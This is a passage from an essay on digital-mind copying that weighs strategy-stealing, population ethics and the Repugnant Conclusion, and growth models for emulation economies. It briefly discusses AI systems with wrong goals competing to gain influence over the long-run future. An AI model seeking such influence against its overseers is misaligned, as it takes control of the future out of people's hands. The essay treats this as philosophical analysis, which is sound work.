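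Hanson's advice is sensible for minds that have a point of view, such as the text-loving descendants, because one can ask them about it. It does not help with Bostrom's outsourcers, which are also products of changing values but are unconscious modules. A world of them would have no experience for a reader to imagine and nobody to get to know.

### Competing now and living well later

Another reply is that people with good aims need not lose, because they can compete as hard as anyone and pursue their aims afterwards. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) proposes that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much. The same could be true of a clan that loves music and one that does not.

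Carl Shulman had earlier compared two civilisations that begin settling an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as it can. Shulman expects them to do almost equally well, because the first can race to the farthest galaxies within reach and create the happy lives when it gets there. Its spacecraft would already carry star charts, engineering knowledge and software, and an instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to that data and a trillionth to the travel time. Over 10 billion light years, that delay would put it a hundredth of a light year behind.

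The result depends heavily on how small the delay is. If two colonisers start 10 light years apart and one is slower by a fraction p, the slower one arrives first only inside a sphere with a radius of about 10/(2p) light years, ignoring the expansion of space. If p is a trillionth, the radius is 5 trillion light years. Colonists can reach only a few billion light years, because distant galaxies are receding, so the two would divide the reachable universe almost equally. If p is 1%, the radius is only 500 light years, a small part of a galaxy about 100,000 light years across.

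Shulman also responds to the worry that such a plan would drift over the ages. Software can compare spare copies of its instructions and correct errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer than in living things. Bostrom agrees about accidents, but he points out that minds also change by growing, learning and adding new abilities, and that nobody can fully predict the results. He suggests that an emulation could appoint a copy of its earlier self as overseer, with the power to reverse any change the earlier self would have disapproved of. Banning experiments altogether would be safer, but he thinks the resulting static world would be undesirable.

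The plan to compete now and enjoy the results later is harder to apply to a clan on a subsistence wage than to spacecraft. A clan that wants more leisure could work as hard as its rivals until growth slows, and rest then. But by that time most of the copies who did the work would have ended without any leisure of their own. Spacecraft lose nothing by waiting unless they are conscious, and Shulman expects them to be mostly fuel and machinery, with little room for thought.

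In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people discussing strategy-stealing conflate the claim that good agents can gain as much influence as their rivals with the claim that this influence would lead to a good outcome. The second claim needs further premises, since people may not know what they want, or may want something that cannot be postponed. Dai also thought that people who care little about the distant future would lose influence to machines that care a great deal about it. Christiano's post had called this a one-time advantage for the machines, but Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano said he too worried that people would give resources to badly designed machines because it seemed a good idea at the time.

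### Rivals who will not bargain

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines where strategy-stealing breaks down. He first distinguishes the people who do the work from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to watch their children at night, the guard does the work, the parents' care for the children directs it, and the children benefit. Carlsmith is sure that biological people will not be competitive workers in the long run. Their values might still compete if capable workers act on them, and he asks whether good values would be at a disadvantage even then.

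He thinks people often confuse such a handicap with ordinary waste. In an arms race, or in the race for unowned stars that Hanson modelled, both sides would prefer that everyone slowed down. If two colonisers share a galaxy worth 100 and use up 60 of it to go faster, each gets 20 instead of 50. The remedy is to agree to slow down and keep to the agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to trust.

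No deal is possible with a rival who wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls these rivals "locusts", though he came to regret the word because it makes them sound like pests. A locust races in order to burn the 60, so it gains nothing from an offer of 50 to stop. Strategy-stealing also fails against locusts. If burning a galaxy gives a 1% gain in speed, colonists with good aims must either burn their galaxies too, and have little left to enjoy, or keep them and fall behind. Agents who only want to make paperclips, a standard example of worthless aims, are easier to bargain with because they need the galaxy's matter for paperclips and will agree to save it.

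Shulman's answer would be to race at first and stop burning resources for speed when few galaxies remain to claim, since extra speed then gains little. This works if stopping then saves a lot of resources and the colonists can hold what they have. Some of Carlsmith's readers think that defending a settled star system will take far fewer resources than attacking it. One put the chance of this at about 80% and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose roughly a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of confident predictions about how wars in space would go.

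Good agents could also be at a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. They may refuse to lie or steal, or the best strategy may require suffering or tyranny that they want to avoid. They may have fragile human bodies to protect. A clan that doesn't care how its successors turn out needn't spend effort checking them, and one that never stops to think may win by moving faster. Carlsmith admits that this argument is something of a cheat, because he can choose the rival to suit it. Almost any set of values would lose to some possible competitor, but that competitor may never exist. Competitors also don't fall into a single ranking, and which one wins can depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

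Whether locusts would appear is therefore very important, and they are more likely if Hanson is right that our descendants will value reproduction directly. A clan that values copies of itself for their own sake and cares about little else is close to what Carlsmith fears. He does not expect full locusts at the start, but he thinks competition favours anyone who comes to value growth or power for its own sake. A few of them would be enough to outcompete the rest, because a rival that gives up everything for growth has at least a 1% advantage over one that keeps up its music, and probably much more.

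### What a remedy would have to target

If competition does threaten worthwhile lives, the people who care about them could in principle pay to preserve them, as people pay for paintings. Bostrom gives three reasons why that might not be enough. Powerful rivals might take these people's wealth, either by robbery or by getting governments to pass laws that do so. The group's values might change over time, with more people leaving it than joining. And the survival of such lives is a public good. If a million people would each gladly give $10 to preserve music-loving minds, none of them has much reason to pay, because one gift out of a million makes almost no difference.

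Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing, subsidising minds that keep their human range, and banning the most dangerous types. Outsourcing would continue where it was most profitable, and the tax would be just high enough for the other minds to thrive. He argues that only a single global authority could do this. A country that taxed its most efficient minds would lose ground to countries that did not, and it might abandon the tax as soon as it foresaw this. Carlsmith also concludes that the best futures need some restraint on agents who value growth for itself. He compares the dangers of the power to impose such restraint to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

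Neither of them relies on a copy limit, and one would probably not help. A limit slows selection through growth, but it leaves employers free to choose which minds to copy. If a trade had places for only a thousand copies, an employer would have even more reason to fill them with the leanest minds. A limit that gave each clan a fixed number of places would protect variety better, but a clan could still alter its own members.

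### How empty a world of growth-seekers would be

Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might have some value. Agents that spread between stars have to build spacecraft and outwit one another, so they would need to be intelligent and keep learning. He thinks consciousness might come with any mind that models itself and reflects on its own thoughts, in which case competition could not remove it without also removing useful abilities. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Beauty is also uncertain, since natural selection made graceful gazelles but people seldom find missiles beautiful. Cooperation between the strong may do nothing for the weak. Such a world might still be as varied as an ecosystem, with new strategies appearing all the time. He compares it to nature today, which contains both good and bad, and adds that there would still be wars. Despite these possible goods, he rejects simply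 letting unlimited competition happen, because he finds it plausible enough that the result would be terrible.

In ForeCast's November 2025 podcast conversation *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith gives a fuller argument about which minds are conscious. He imagines a person who finds that her brain is a computer made of gold. If engineers rebuilt it in silver and ran the same program, she would behave exactly as before. She would still look inward and report that she is conscious, because no step in the program checks what the computer is made of. He finds it hard to believe that this report would be true with the gold brain and false with the silver one.

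This argument supports the view that a faithful emulation of a conscious person would be conscious, if the brain works like a computer, which Carlsmith does not take for granted. It gives much less reason to think the emulation's successors would be conscious. The argument depends on the program staying the same, whereas Alexander's tweaks would alter the program and Bostrom's outsourcing would break it up. Each small change might leave the emulation's reports about her experience the same, yet the process could end with a module that only does arithmetic and makes no reports.

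Carlsmith makes a further point that favours Hanson. When a system develops gradually, its parts come to depend on all the properties of the other parts, including ones that did not matter at first. His example is ATP, the molecule that carries energy in living cells, which engineers may be unable to replace without redesigning everything around it. Carlsmith raises this as a difficulty for arguments that scientists could replace a brain piece by piece. But if the parts of a mind depend on each other in this way, cutting consciousness or play out of an emulation would also be expensive, and employers might leave them in for a long time.

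This protection would fail once engineers could build efficient workers without starting from a human brain. An emulation who manages a team needs to notice her own mistakes and guess what others think of her, and if Carlsmith is right, a mind that can do those things may well be conscious. Most work might not require these abilities. If one conscious manager directs a million unconscious modules, consciousness survives because it is useful, but only in about one worker in a million.

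## What population ethics says about very large, poor populations

Defenders of free copying can argue from population size alone if copies are conscious and have lives above the neutral level, meaning lives that are at least slightly good for them. They also need the premise that one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater. It follows that a large enough population of poor copies is better than any given population of rich people.

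Suppose 10 billion people each have a life worth 50 points above the neutral level, for a total of 500 billion points. If free copying instead produced 10 trillion emulations with lives worth 1 point each, the total would be 10 trillion, twenty times as much. Any number of emulations above 500 billion would give a higher total than the 10 billion people. A defender of free copying can make this argument without claiming that the emulations are very happy, or that any rich person would swap places with one.

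The second premise is the total view, a position in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live. Greaves points out in *Population axiology*, a review of the field, that the total view needs a zero point on the welfare scale, or neutral level, which philosophers usually place where a life becomes worth living. Survey estimates of this level vary widely, and the copies' total depends on it far more than the rich people's does. If the true neutral level were 2 points higher, the rich population's total would fall by 4%, while the copies' total would go from plus 10 trillion to minus 10 trillion.

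### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies a conclusion that the philosopher Derek Parfit found hard to accept and called the Repugnant Conclusion. His standard version, from 1984, states that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. An economy of copyable minds might actually produce such a population.

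Many philosophers have treated the Repugnant Conclusion as a reason to reject any theory that implies it. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues for accepting it, using a variant of a proof by Parfit that compares three worlds.

| World | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same 1 million | 101 | 200 million in all |
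| | 99 million others | 1 | |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+ | 3 | 300 million |

Huemer argues that world A+ is better than world A because everybody in A gains a point of welfare and the added people have lives worth living, so nobody in either world has a selfish reason to prefer A. World Z is better than A+ because it has the same people, with higher total and average welfare, shared equally. Z is therefore better than A. Similar steps lead to worlds with still more people and still lower welfare, and so to the Repugnant Conclusion.

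An economy with free copying looks more like A+ than like Z, since a few owners of capital get richer and a great many copies live on wages. If everyone already alive would gain, a defender of free copying needs only the step from A to A+. Huemer says that opponents attack this step more than any other, but it is easier to accept than the whole argument. It is harder to ensure that everyone already alive gains, because workers without capital lose from copying unless somebody compensates them.

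Huemer also gives reasons to distrust the feeling of repugnance. People who compare A with Z may be asking which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live. People cannot picture large numbers, so a billion years of some pleasure sounds hardly better than a million. They are also bad at adding up small amounts. Folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times would make it about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. A slightly good life is also easy to mistake for a slightly bad one.

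Huemer reports a proposal by the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö to correct for self-interest by having people choose between a small chance of living in A, with a large chance of ceasing to exist, and the certainty of living in Z. With Huemer's numbers, that could be a 1 in 100 chance of a life at 100 against a certain life at 3, and the certain life looks much more attractive in that comparison. Tännsjö and another philosopher, Jesper Ryberg, also suggest that well-off people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living. That would make Z less dreadful, because it would be full of lives like theirs, but it would also weaken the case for free copying. If a comfortable life today is barely worth living, a life of twelve-hour working days without savings may well not be worth living.

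Huemer also describes a couple deciding whether to have a third child. A friend advises against it because they would be slightly worse off. They have the child anyway, and twenty years later, at dinner with their daughter, the friend remarks that it would have been better if she had never been born. Most people would find the advice reasonable and the remark offensive, although the friend makes the same claim both times. Huemer concludes that people undervalue lives that have not begun, and the same bias may affect how they judge a trillion possible copies. However, the remark might offend simply because it is cruel to say to someone's face.

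Large numbers cannot fully explain why the repugnant conclusion seems repugnant. A commenter on *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, a forum post that rejects the total view, noted that the same principles give disturbing results with only two people. On the total view, nothing is lost if one person dies painlessly and an equally happy person takes their place, as long as nobody else is affected. Among emulations, this could happen every day, since an employer could delete a worker and start a newer one on the same hardware.

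### Rival theories and what they cost

On the average view, one population is better than another if its average welfare is higher. Free copying then looks very bad, because adding the 10 trillion copies to the 10 billion rich people would cut average welfare from 50 to about 1.05, even if no rich person lost anything.

The average view implies what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion, that creating tormented people can be better than creating mildly contented ones. Starting from 10 billion rich people at plus 50, adding 1 billion tormented copies at minus 50 lowers the average to about 41, whereas adding 10 billion mildly contented copies at plus 1 lowers it to 25.5. The view also makes the value of a new life depend on how many people lived in the past, such as the ancient Egyptians, and how happy they were.

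The average view also does not reliably rule out a vast, poor population. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that every candidate theory in population economics implies some version of the Repugnant Conclusion once it counts people whose lives the choice does not affect, such as people who have already died. Suppose 100 billion past people had lives averaging 10 points below the neutral level. Adding the 10 billion rich people brings the average over all of history to about minus 4.5, while adding the 10 trillion copies brings it to about plus 0.9. The average view then favours the copies.

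Other theories compromise between the two views by counting each extra life for less the more lives there already are. They roughly agree with the total view when the population is small and with the average view when it is large. An emulation economy would be very large, so there they have the same problems as the average view. One version, which the philosopher Ted Sider constructed as a counterexample and did not recommend, avoids the Sadistic Conclusion by giving the most weight to whoever is best off. But if Jim's welfare is 100 and Bob's is 20, this version implies that moving 40 points from Jim to Bob makes the world worse.

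A critical-level view subtracts a constant from the welfare of each life before adding them up. If the constant is 5, a copy at 1 point counts as minus 4, and 10 trillion such copies count as minus 40 trillion, while each rich person at 50 points counts as plus 45. This is close to what many supporters of restriction seem to think, that a life should be clearly good before anyone creates it.

This view also has a sadistic result. A tormented copy at minus 50 counts as minus 55, and fourteen mildly contented copies count as minus 56, so creating the fourteen would be worse than creating the tormented one. Greaves describes a dilemma in choosing the constant. A low constant leads to nearly the same Repugnant Conclusion, because a vast population just above the constant still outweighs a small, excellent one. A high constant makes the sadistic results worse, because creating fairly good lives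 then counts as bad.

Person-affecting views hold that morality is about making people happy and not about making happy people, as the philosopher Jan Narveson put it. On such a view, the welfare of possible copies is no reason to create them. Copying matters only for its effect on people who will exist anyway, so whether it is good depends on who owns the capital and whether the winners compensate the losers.

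The idea that making a copy is neither better nor worse than not making her is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Suppose it means that the two outcomes are equally good. Then making her with a life at welfare level 5 is as good as not making her, and so is making her with a life at level 100. The two lives would have to be equally good, which is plainly false. Other versions count only the people who exist whichever option is chosen. A government using that rule would have no reason to prefer a future of blissful emulations to a future of different emulations in torment. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) add in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

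Some philosophers conclude that outcomes with different people cannot be ranked. Parfit (2016) replies to the related view that no outcome can be better or worse in any impersonal sense. He writes that, on this view, a world in which everyone's life was full of suffering would not be worse than one in which everyone had a very good life. He calls this another repugnant conclusion.

Another version ranks outcomes by how far each person who exists falls short of the best life they could have had. This supports the case against free copying. If an emulation has a life at level 1 and could have had one at level 5 with fewer competitors, her existence involves a harm of 4, so it would be better not to create her than to create her poor. But the same reasoning rules out creating someone with a wonderful life if she could have had a slightly better one.

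Person-affecting views also have different implications once the copies exist. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the difficulties about possible people no longer apply, because the copies are actual people with claims like anyone else's. A voter who opposed copying on person-affecting grounds would have to give the copies' interests full weight if the voter lost and the copies were made.

### Good lives and bad lives

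Many people believe that if someone's life would be miserable, that is a strong reason not to create them, but if it would be happy, that is only a weak reason to create them, or no reason at all. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. It matters here because no market would give every copy the same welfare. If 1% of the 10 trillion copies had lives at minus 50, there would be 100 billion miserable minds, ten times as many as the whole rich population. On the total view the result is still good, since the other copies' 9.9 trillion points of welfare outweigh the 5 trillion points of misery. If only the bad lives count, it is a catastrophe. If 2% were miserable, the sum would be below zero and the result would be bad on the total view too, so a small share of miserable lives can outweigh a vast number of barely good ones.

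Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, collect several reasons for giving extra weight to suffering. Some people think that no amount of mild pleasure can make up for torture. Others hold that a person who exists in misery is badly off, while a person who is never created misses nothing. Epicurean and Buddhist traditions see happiness as the absence of suffering, so creating a happy mind adds nothing that was lacking. Sotala and Gloor accept that the most consistent of these views have far-reaching implications. Such views treat a new life as neutral at best, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated wishes, so they count against having ordinary children as well as against copying.

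Shulman and Bostrom describe a milder form, in which people have a duty to keep the future's total welfare above zero but not to fill the future with happy minds. Someone who holds this view might favour creating only enough happy emulations to balance the miserable ones.

### What the impossibility theorems show

Each of these theories has a serious drawback, and a series of proofs, many by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that every theory must have one. Each proof starts with conditions that almost everyone finds compelling and shows that no theory can meet them all.

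A simplified version of the argument can use Huemer's worlds. Suppose someone thinks that A, with a million people at 100, is better than Z, with 100 million people at 3. She will presumably still prefer A if it has one extra person with a slightly bad life. Now add a condition against sadism, that creating good lives is never worse than creating bad ones. A with 99 million extra people at 1 is then at least as good as A with the one bad life, and therefore better than Z. But Z has the same number of people as the enlarged A, more total welfare and perfect equality, so Z must be better. To avoid this contradiction, she has to give up her preference for A, the condition against sadism, the equality principle that ranks Z above the enlarged A, or the assumption that "better than" is transitive.

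According to Greaves, every impossibility theorem in population ethics so far includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative of it. Accepting the conclusion therefore avoids all the theorems, and the total view meets their other conditions. Some philosophers instead deny that a series of small steps leads from an excellent life to a barely good one, allow that some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as others, or let the ranking of two options depend on which other options are available. Asking which outcome a person ought to choose, rather than which is better, does not avoid the problem, because Arrhenius has proved similar theorems about choice.

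Someone who thinks that adding good lives can make the world worse may not find the condition against sadism persuasive, since adding enough barely good lives to an excellent world could then do more damage than adding a few terrible ones. A more recent theorem largely avoids this objection by using no principle about adding good lives. It assumes instead that a large enough population of terrible lives is worse, taken by itself, than any population of good ones. Combined with conditions for comparing the same people at different levels of welfare, this assumption implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which some unaffected people exist in the background.

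*Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* gives the plainest reading of these results, which is that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, though the theorems do not show which one.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al. 2021), 29 scholars agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that we have no reason to doubt ethics itself just because many plausible principles lead to that conclusion, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they took no position on population policy. Their reasons differed. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, some think the theorems are good arguments for it, and some doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the question to have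 an answer.

Zuber and colleagues also report that Parfit changed his mind about method late in his career. He called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", since a strong argument does not fail merely because its conclusion seems implausible. Their statement is better evidence of what specialists think than of who is right, since most of its arguments were already in print. For the dispute about copying, the statement means that critics cannot refute the defenders just by showing that the defenders' reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the defenders cannot cite the signatories as allies.

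Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, still maintain that the Repugnant Conclusion is unacceptable on its face and that it is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters, not only the total view. If they are right, supporters of restriction have to solve the problem as much as their opponents do.

### Whether the market would reach the best population

Zuber and colleagues argue in their statement that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion without ever recommending a vast, poor population in practice, because real resources are limited. Copying is a good test of this because the market and the total view may favour populations of different sizes.

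Suppose energy and hardware are fixed at an amount R and all emulations share them equally. If each consumes c, there are R/c of them. Let c₀ be the neutral consumption level, and let each emulation's welfare be ln(c/c₀). That is zero at c₀ and negative below it, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Total welfare is then

W = (R/c) · ln(c/c₀)

As c rises, total welfare changes at a rate of (R/c²) · (1 − ln(c/c₀)), which is zero when ln(c/c₀) = 1. Total welfare is therefore greatest at c = e × c₀, about 2.7 times the neutral level.

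Adding one more copy gives the same result. She gains ln(c/c₀) by existing, but she uses c units that the others would have consumed. Each unit is worth 1/c in welfare at that level of consumption, so the others lose a total of 1. Adding copies is therefore an improvement only while each new copy's life is worth more than 1.

The table assumes enough resources to keep a trillion emulations exactly at the neutral level.

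| Consumption of each, as a multiple of c₀ | Emulations, billions | Welfare of each | Total welfare, billions | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,111 | −0.11 | −117 | −32% |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.10 | 87 | 24% |
| 2.7 | 368 | 1.00 | 368 | 100% |
| 4 | 250 | 1.39 | 347 | 94% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.30 | 230 | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.61 | 46 | 13% |

Nothing in a free market stops copying when total welfare peaks. Hanson's lawyer agrees to be copied if the copy's life is worth having, meaning ln(c/c₀) is above zero, and neither she nor the lender counts the combined loss of 1 point to everyone else. If copying continues until c falls to 1.1 times c₀, where lives are just above neutral, the market produces about 24% of the welfare that the same resources could support. If copying stops when c is 4 times c₀, the market produces 94%.

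An extra copy does no net harm in money terms, but the transfer it causes from other copies to hardware owners still reduces total welfare, because a unit of consumption matters much more to a poor copy than to a rich owner.

The idea that population size must be traded off against quality of life is much older than the debate about copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that on utilitarian principles population should grow beyond the point of greatest average happiness, until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. That point is the peak in the table. The economists James Meade and Partha Dasgupta later turned this into a formal rule for the optimum population, and the calculation above is a simple case of that rule.

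Where the market ends up depends on how the neutral level, c₀, compares with the cost of hardware. An emulation who loved her work might have a good life with nothing beyond her running costs. Competition could not then push her down to c₀, because she would stop running first, and a subsistence wage might even be close to the optimum. But if a life on bare running costs is worse than nothing, and employers find workers who are afraid to stop or not free to, pay can fall below c₀. Mistakes in that direction are more serious, because total welfare at half of c₀ is almost four times as far below zero as the peak is above it.

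The factor of 2.7 also depends on the assumption that workers cannot add to the resources they share. If an extra worker adds most of what she consumes to output, the others give up much less than 1. The best level is c₀eˢ, where s is the share of output that goes to the fixed resource. With a land share of 0.1, as in the earlier wage example, and capital that grows in step with the workforce, the best level is only 1.105 times neutral. On the total view, the market that stops at 1.1 would then be almost right, and one that stopped at 4 would lose nearly all of the achievable value. The total view therefore supports a crowded, poor world while newcomers still produce most of what they use, but counts against one as energy and matter run short.

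A person can also accept the Repugnant Conclusion without agreeing with the total view about which population is best. The forum post on fixed resources proposes scoring a population by its average welfare multiplied by the logarithm of its size. This score implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because a large enough population of barely good lives outscores any small population of excellent lives. But with the resources in the table, the highest-scoring population is a million emulations who each consume a million times the neutral level.

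With fixed resources, the planned population at 2.7 times neutral is better than the market population at 1.1 on the total view, the average view and any critical-level view with a constant of zero or more. The ranking of the market population against a small, rich one depends on the view. Compared with 10 billion people at 100 times neutral, the market population is better on the total view, with 87 billion points against 46 billion, but much worse on the average view. A defender of free copying can therefore use the total view against a rule that keeps numbers very low, but not against a moderate copy limit.

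### Minds designed to be happy

The planned population in the table consists of ordinary emulations, and on the total view there may be much better uses for the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people do. Emulations already have some of the advantages of super-beneficiaries. If the energy that sustains a person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

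Designed minds could have greater welfare than people, because engineers would not have to keep the limits that evolution placed on human welfare. Human appetites fade once satisfied, and boredom reduces the pleasure that remains. Evolution may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire but cannot gain as many from any single meal. If welfare consists of satisfied desires, engineers could make minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for a particular red button to be pressed at least once. Some philosophers would not count such wishes toward welfare, but Shulman and Bostrom think that minds could also have easily satisfied desires for friendship, knowledge and achievement.

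Suppose designers could add 3 points to the welfare of a mind at the neutral consumption level. A trillion such minds would have 3 trillion points, eight times the planned population's total and about 35 times the market's. A competitive labour market would not produce such minds, because employers pay for work, not enjoyment. Making an emulation that happy might also change her so much that she was no longer the person who agreed to be copied.

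Human-sized minds may not produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources. Shulman and Bostrom note that if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it needs, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones. It would be a coincidence if the best size were exactly human. On the total view, then, trillions of poor workers are better than a small rich population but much worse than the best population someone could build with the same hardware.

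This takes away the defenders' claim that free copying gives the best outcome, but it also gives the total view a consequence that many people will find harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries existed and everyone followed the total view, people would have to hand over all their resources and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who sees such claims as a reason not to create these beings.

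### Whether identical copies count separately

All these totals assume that a thousand copies of one person count as a thousand people. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that running the same program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. One commenter on the forum post disagreed, saying that millions of identical, isolated villages seemed no more valuable than one, so a single slightly happier village would be better than all of them. The commenter added that nearly identical lives may also add less value than different ones.

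Exact duplicates would be rare in an emulation economy, because two copies diverge as soon as they see different things. The rule for valuing near-duplicates therefore matters much more than the rule for exact ones. If the trillion workers come from 1,000 clans of a billion copies each, and a clan's value grows only with the square root of its size, then each clan counts as about 32,000 lives and the whole economy as 32 million. In that case, 10 billion varied people would outweigh it even if they were poor.

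A discount of this kind also has to apply to bad lives, which is hard to believe. If all billion members of a clan were in agony, the square-root rule would count them as about 32,000 sufferers. But a copy in pain is no better off because someone just like her is also in pain. One could discount only the good lives, arguing that variety is valuable in itself, but then the discount would measure the value of variety and not the welfare of the copies.

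For person-affecting views, it also matters whether a copy is a new person. Shulman and Bostrom say in a note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If copying benefits somebody who already exists, a person-affecting theorist can favour it without giving any weight to possible people. Gustafsson and Kosonen develop this possibility in *Prudential Longtermism* with an example in which someone will become one or two emulations, all with the same high welfare while they run.

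| Option | Years the first emulation runs | Years the second runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | none |
| A+ | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

If the first emulation gives the original what matters in survival, adding a second should not take that away, so A+ is at least as good for her as A. B is better than A+, because one emulation loses a year and the other gains two, so B is also better for her than A. By the same reasoning, a huge number of copies with barely good lives can be better for one person than a few copies with excellent lives. This is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that applies to one person's self-interest.

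On this account, the lawyer who becomes 5,000 poor copies may have benefited, and a person-affecting view no longer gives grounds to object to her choice. However, each copy would have the same reason to make further copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen expect the number of copies to explode, leaving everyone competing for hardware, and they suggest that copies could avoid this by merging at regular intervals so that their interests coincide. The argument also assumes that what matters in survival is some form of mental continuity, either of memory or of the stream of consciousness, and it does not apply to an original who regards her copies as other people.

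### Choosing without a settled theory

Nobody can be certain which of these theories is true, and the number of copies makes even an unlikely one hard to ignore. Suppose free copying lowered the welfare of 10 billion existing people by 1 point each and created 10 trillion copies with lives worth 1 point. Someone who is 95% sure that new lives add nothing, and 5% sure of the total view, would calculate an expected gain of 500 billion points against a loss of 10 billion. They would break even with a credence of only 0.1% in the total view. The calculation assumes that a point means the same on both theories. The same reasoning can also count against free copying, because a small credence in the view that only bad lives count would be multiplied by the number of miserable copies.

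Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing people, even if one thinks super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of everything. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the third policy is 99.99% as good as the best option. They think it may also be more than 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human point of view, because total wealth would be enormous.

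The second figure looks too high if welfare is logarithmic. If humans could each consume a trillion times the neutral level with all the resources, their welfare would be 27.6. With 0.01% of the resources, it would be 18.4, or two thirds as much. People who care little about wealth beyond some point would put that fraction higher. Even at two thirds, each side gives up far less than it would lose if the other got everything.

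The compromise divides resources between people and digital minds, but it does not settle how many digital minds should share the larger part. To address this, Shulman and Bostrom consider what societies would do if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden debris. They expect limits on reproduction, such as a quota of permits or a bond that would-be parents must post to cover their children's needs. Bostrom and Shulman later wrote that rules on digital reproduction must prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives.

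A bond of this kind limits copying by regulating the quality of each life rather than the number of copies. If every new copy had to start with enough capital to consume 2.7 times the neutral level permanently, and resources were fixed, the number of copies would settle at the total view's optimum. Regulators would first have to know the neutral level, and they would have to lower the requirement wherever extra copies still add to total output most of what they use.

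## How much growth a limit on copying would cost

A rule that kept copies few and comfortable would also keep the economy smaller than it would be under free copying. Defenders of free copying count this lost growth against any such rule. They argue first that more copies produce more output, because every copy is a worker, and second that rivalry makes producers more efficient and inventive. A copy limit would directly restrict output by capping the number of workers, but it would only partly restrict rivalry. Twenty law firms that share 2,000 places for copies could still compete for clients, though the best firm could no longer expand by duplicating its best team.

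### Workers made in factories

A country can add factories as fast as its savings allow, but it cannot expand its workforce the same way. Each extra machine therefore adds less output than the one before, and long-run growth depends on slow improvements in technology. Copying minds would remove the limit on labor, because new computers could run additional workers.

Hanson worked out the effect in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), which covers emulations and any other machine able to replace a person. He adds a term for computers to the usual output formula:

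Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Mᶜ

M stands for ordinary computers, K for all other capital, and L for human and machine workers together. Hanson sets a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. While people do all the work, output grows by

g = (1% + a × 1.5% + c × 34.7%) / (1 − b − c) = 4.3% a year

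Once machine workers are cheap enough, investors buy them as they would buy any other computer, and labour's exponent joins that of computers:

g = (1% + (a + c) × 34.7%) / (1 − a − b − c) = 45% a year

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Cheaper computers now make labour cheaper too, and the divisor falls from 0.48 to 0.23 because extra output can buy extra workers, who produce more output. The falling price of computers matters most. If the price stopped falling, the second formula would give 1% / 0.23, or 4.3% a year, the same rate as before copying.

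The first formula also gives the growth lost to a copy limit if the 1.5% is replaced with the rate at which the limit allows the number of workers to grow.

| Rule | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 45% | 18 months |
| Fixed number of minds, needed only for jobs worth 5% of output | 31% | 27 months |
| Number of workers may grow 10% a year | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Fixed number of workers | 3.5% | 20 years |

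If only full minds can do the work, a strict limit prevents nearly all of the extra growth. If machines without minds can do most of the work, as Shulman suggested, the limit prevents much less growth.

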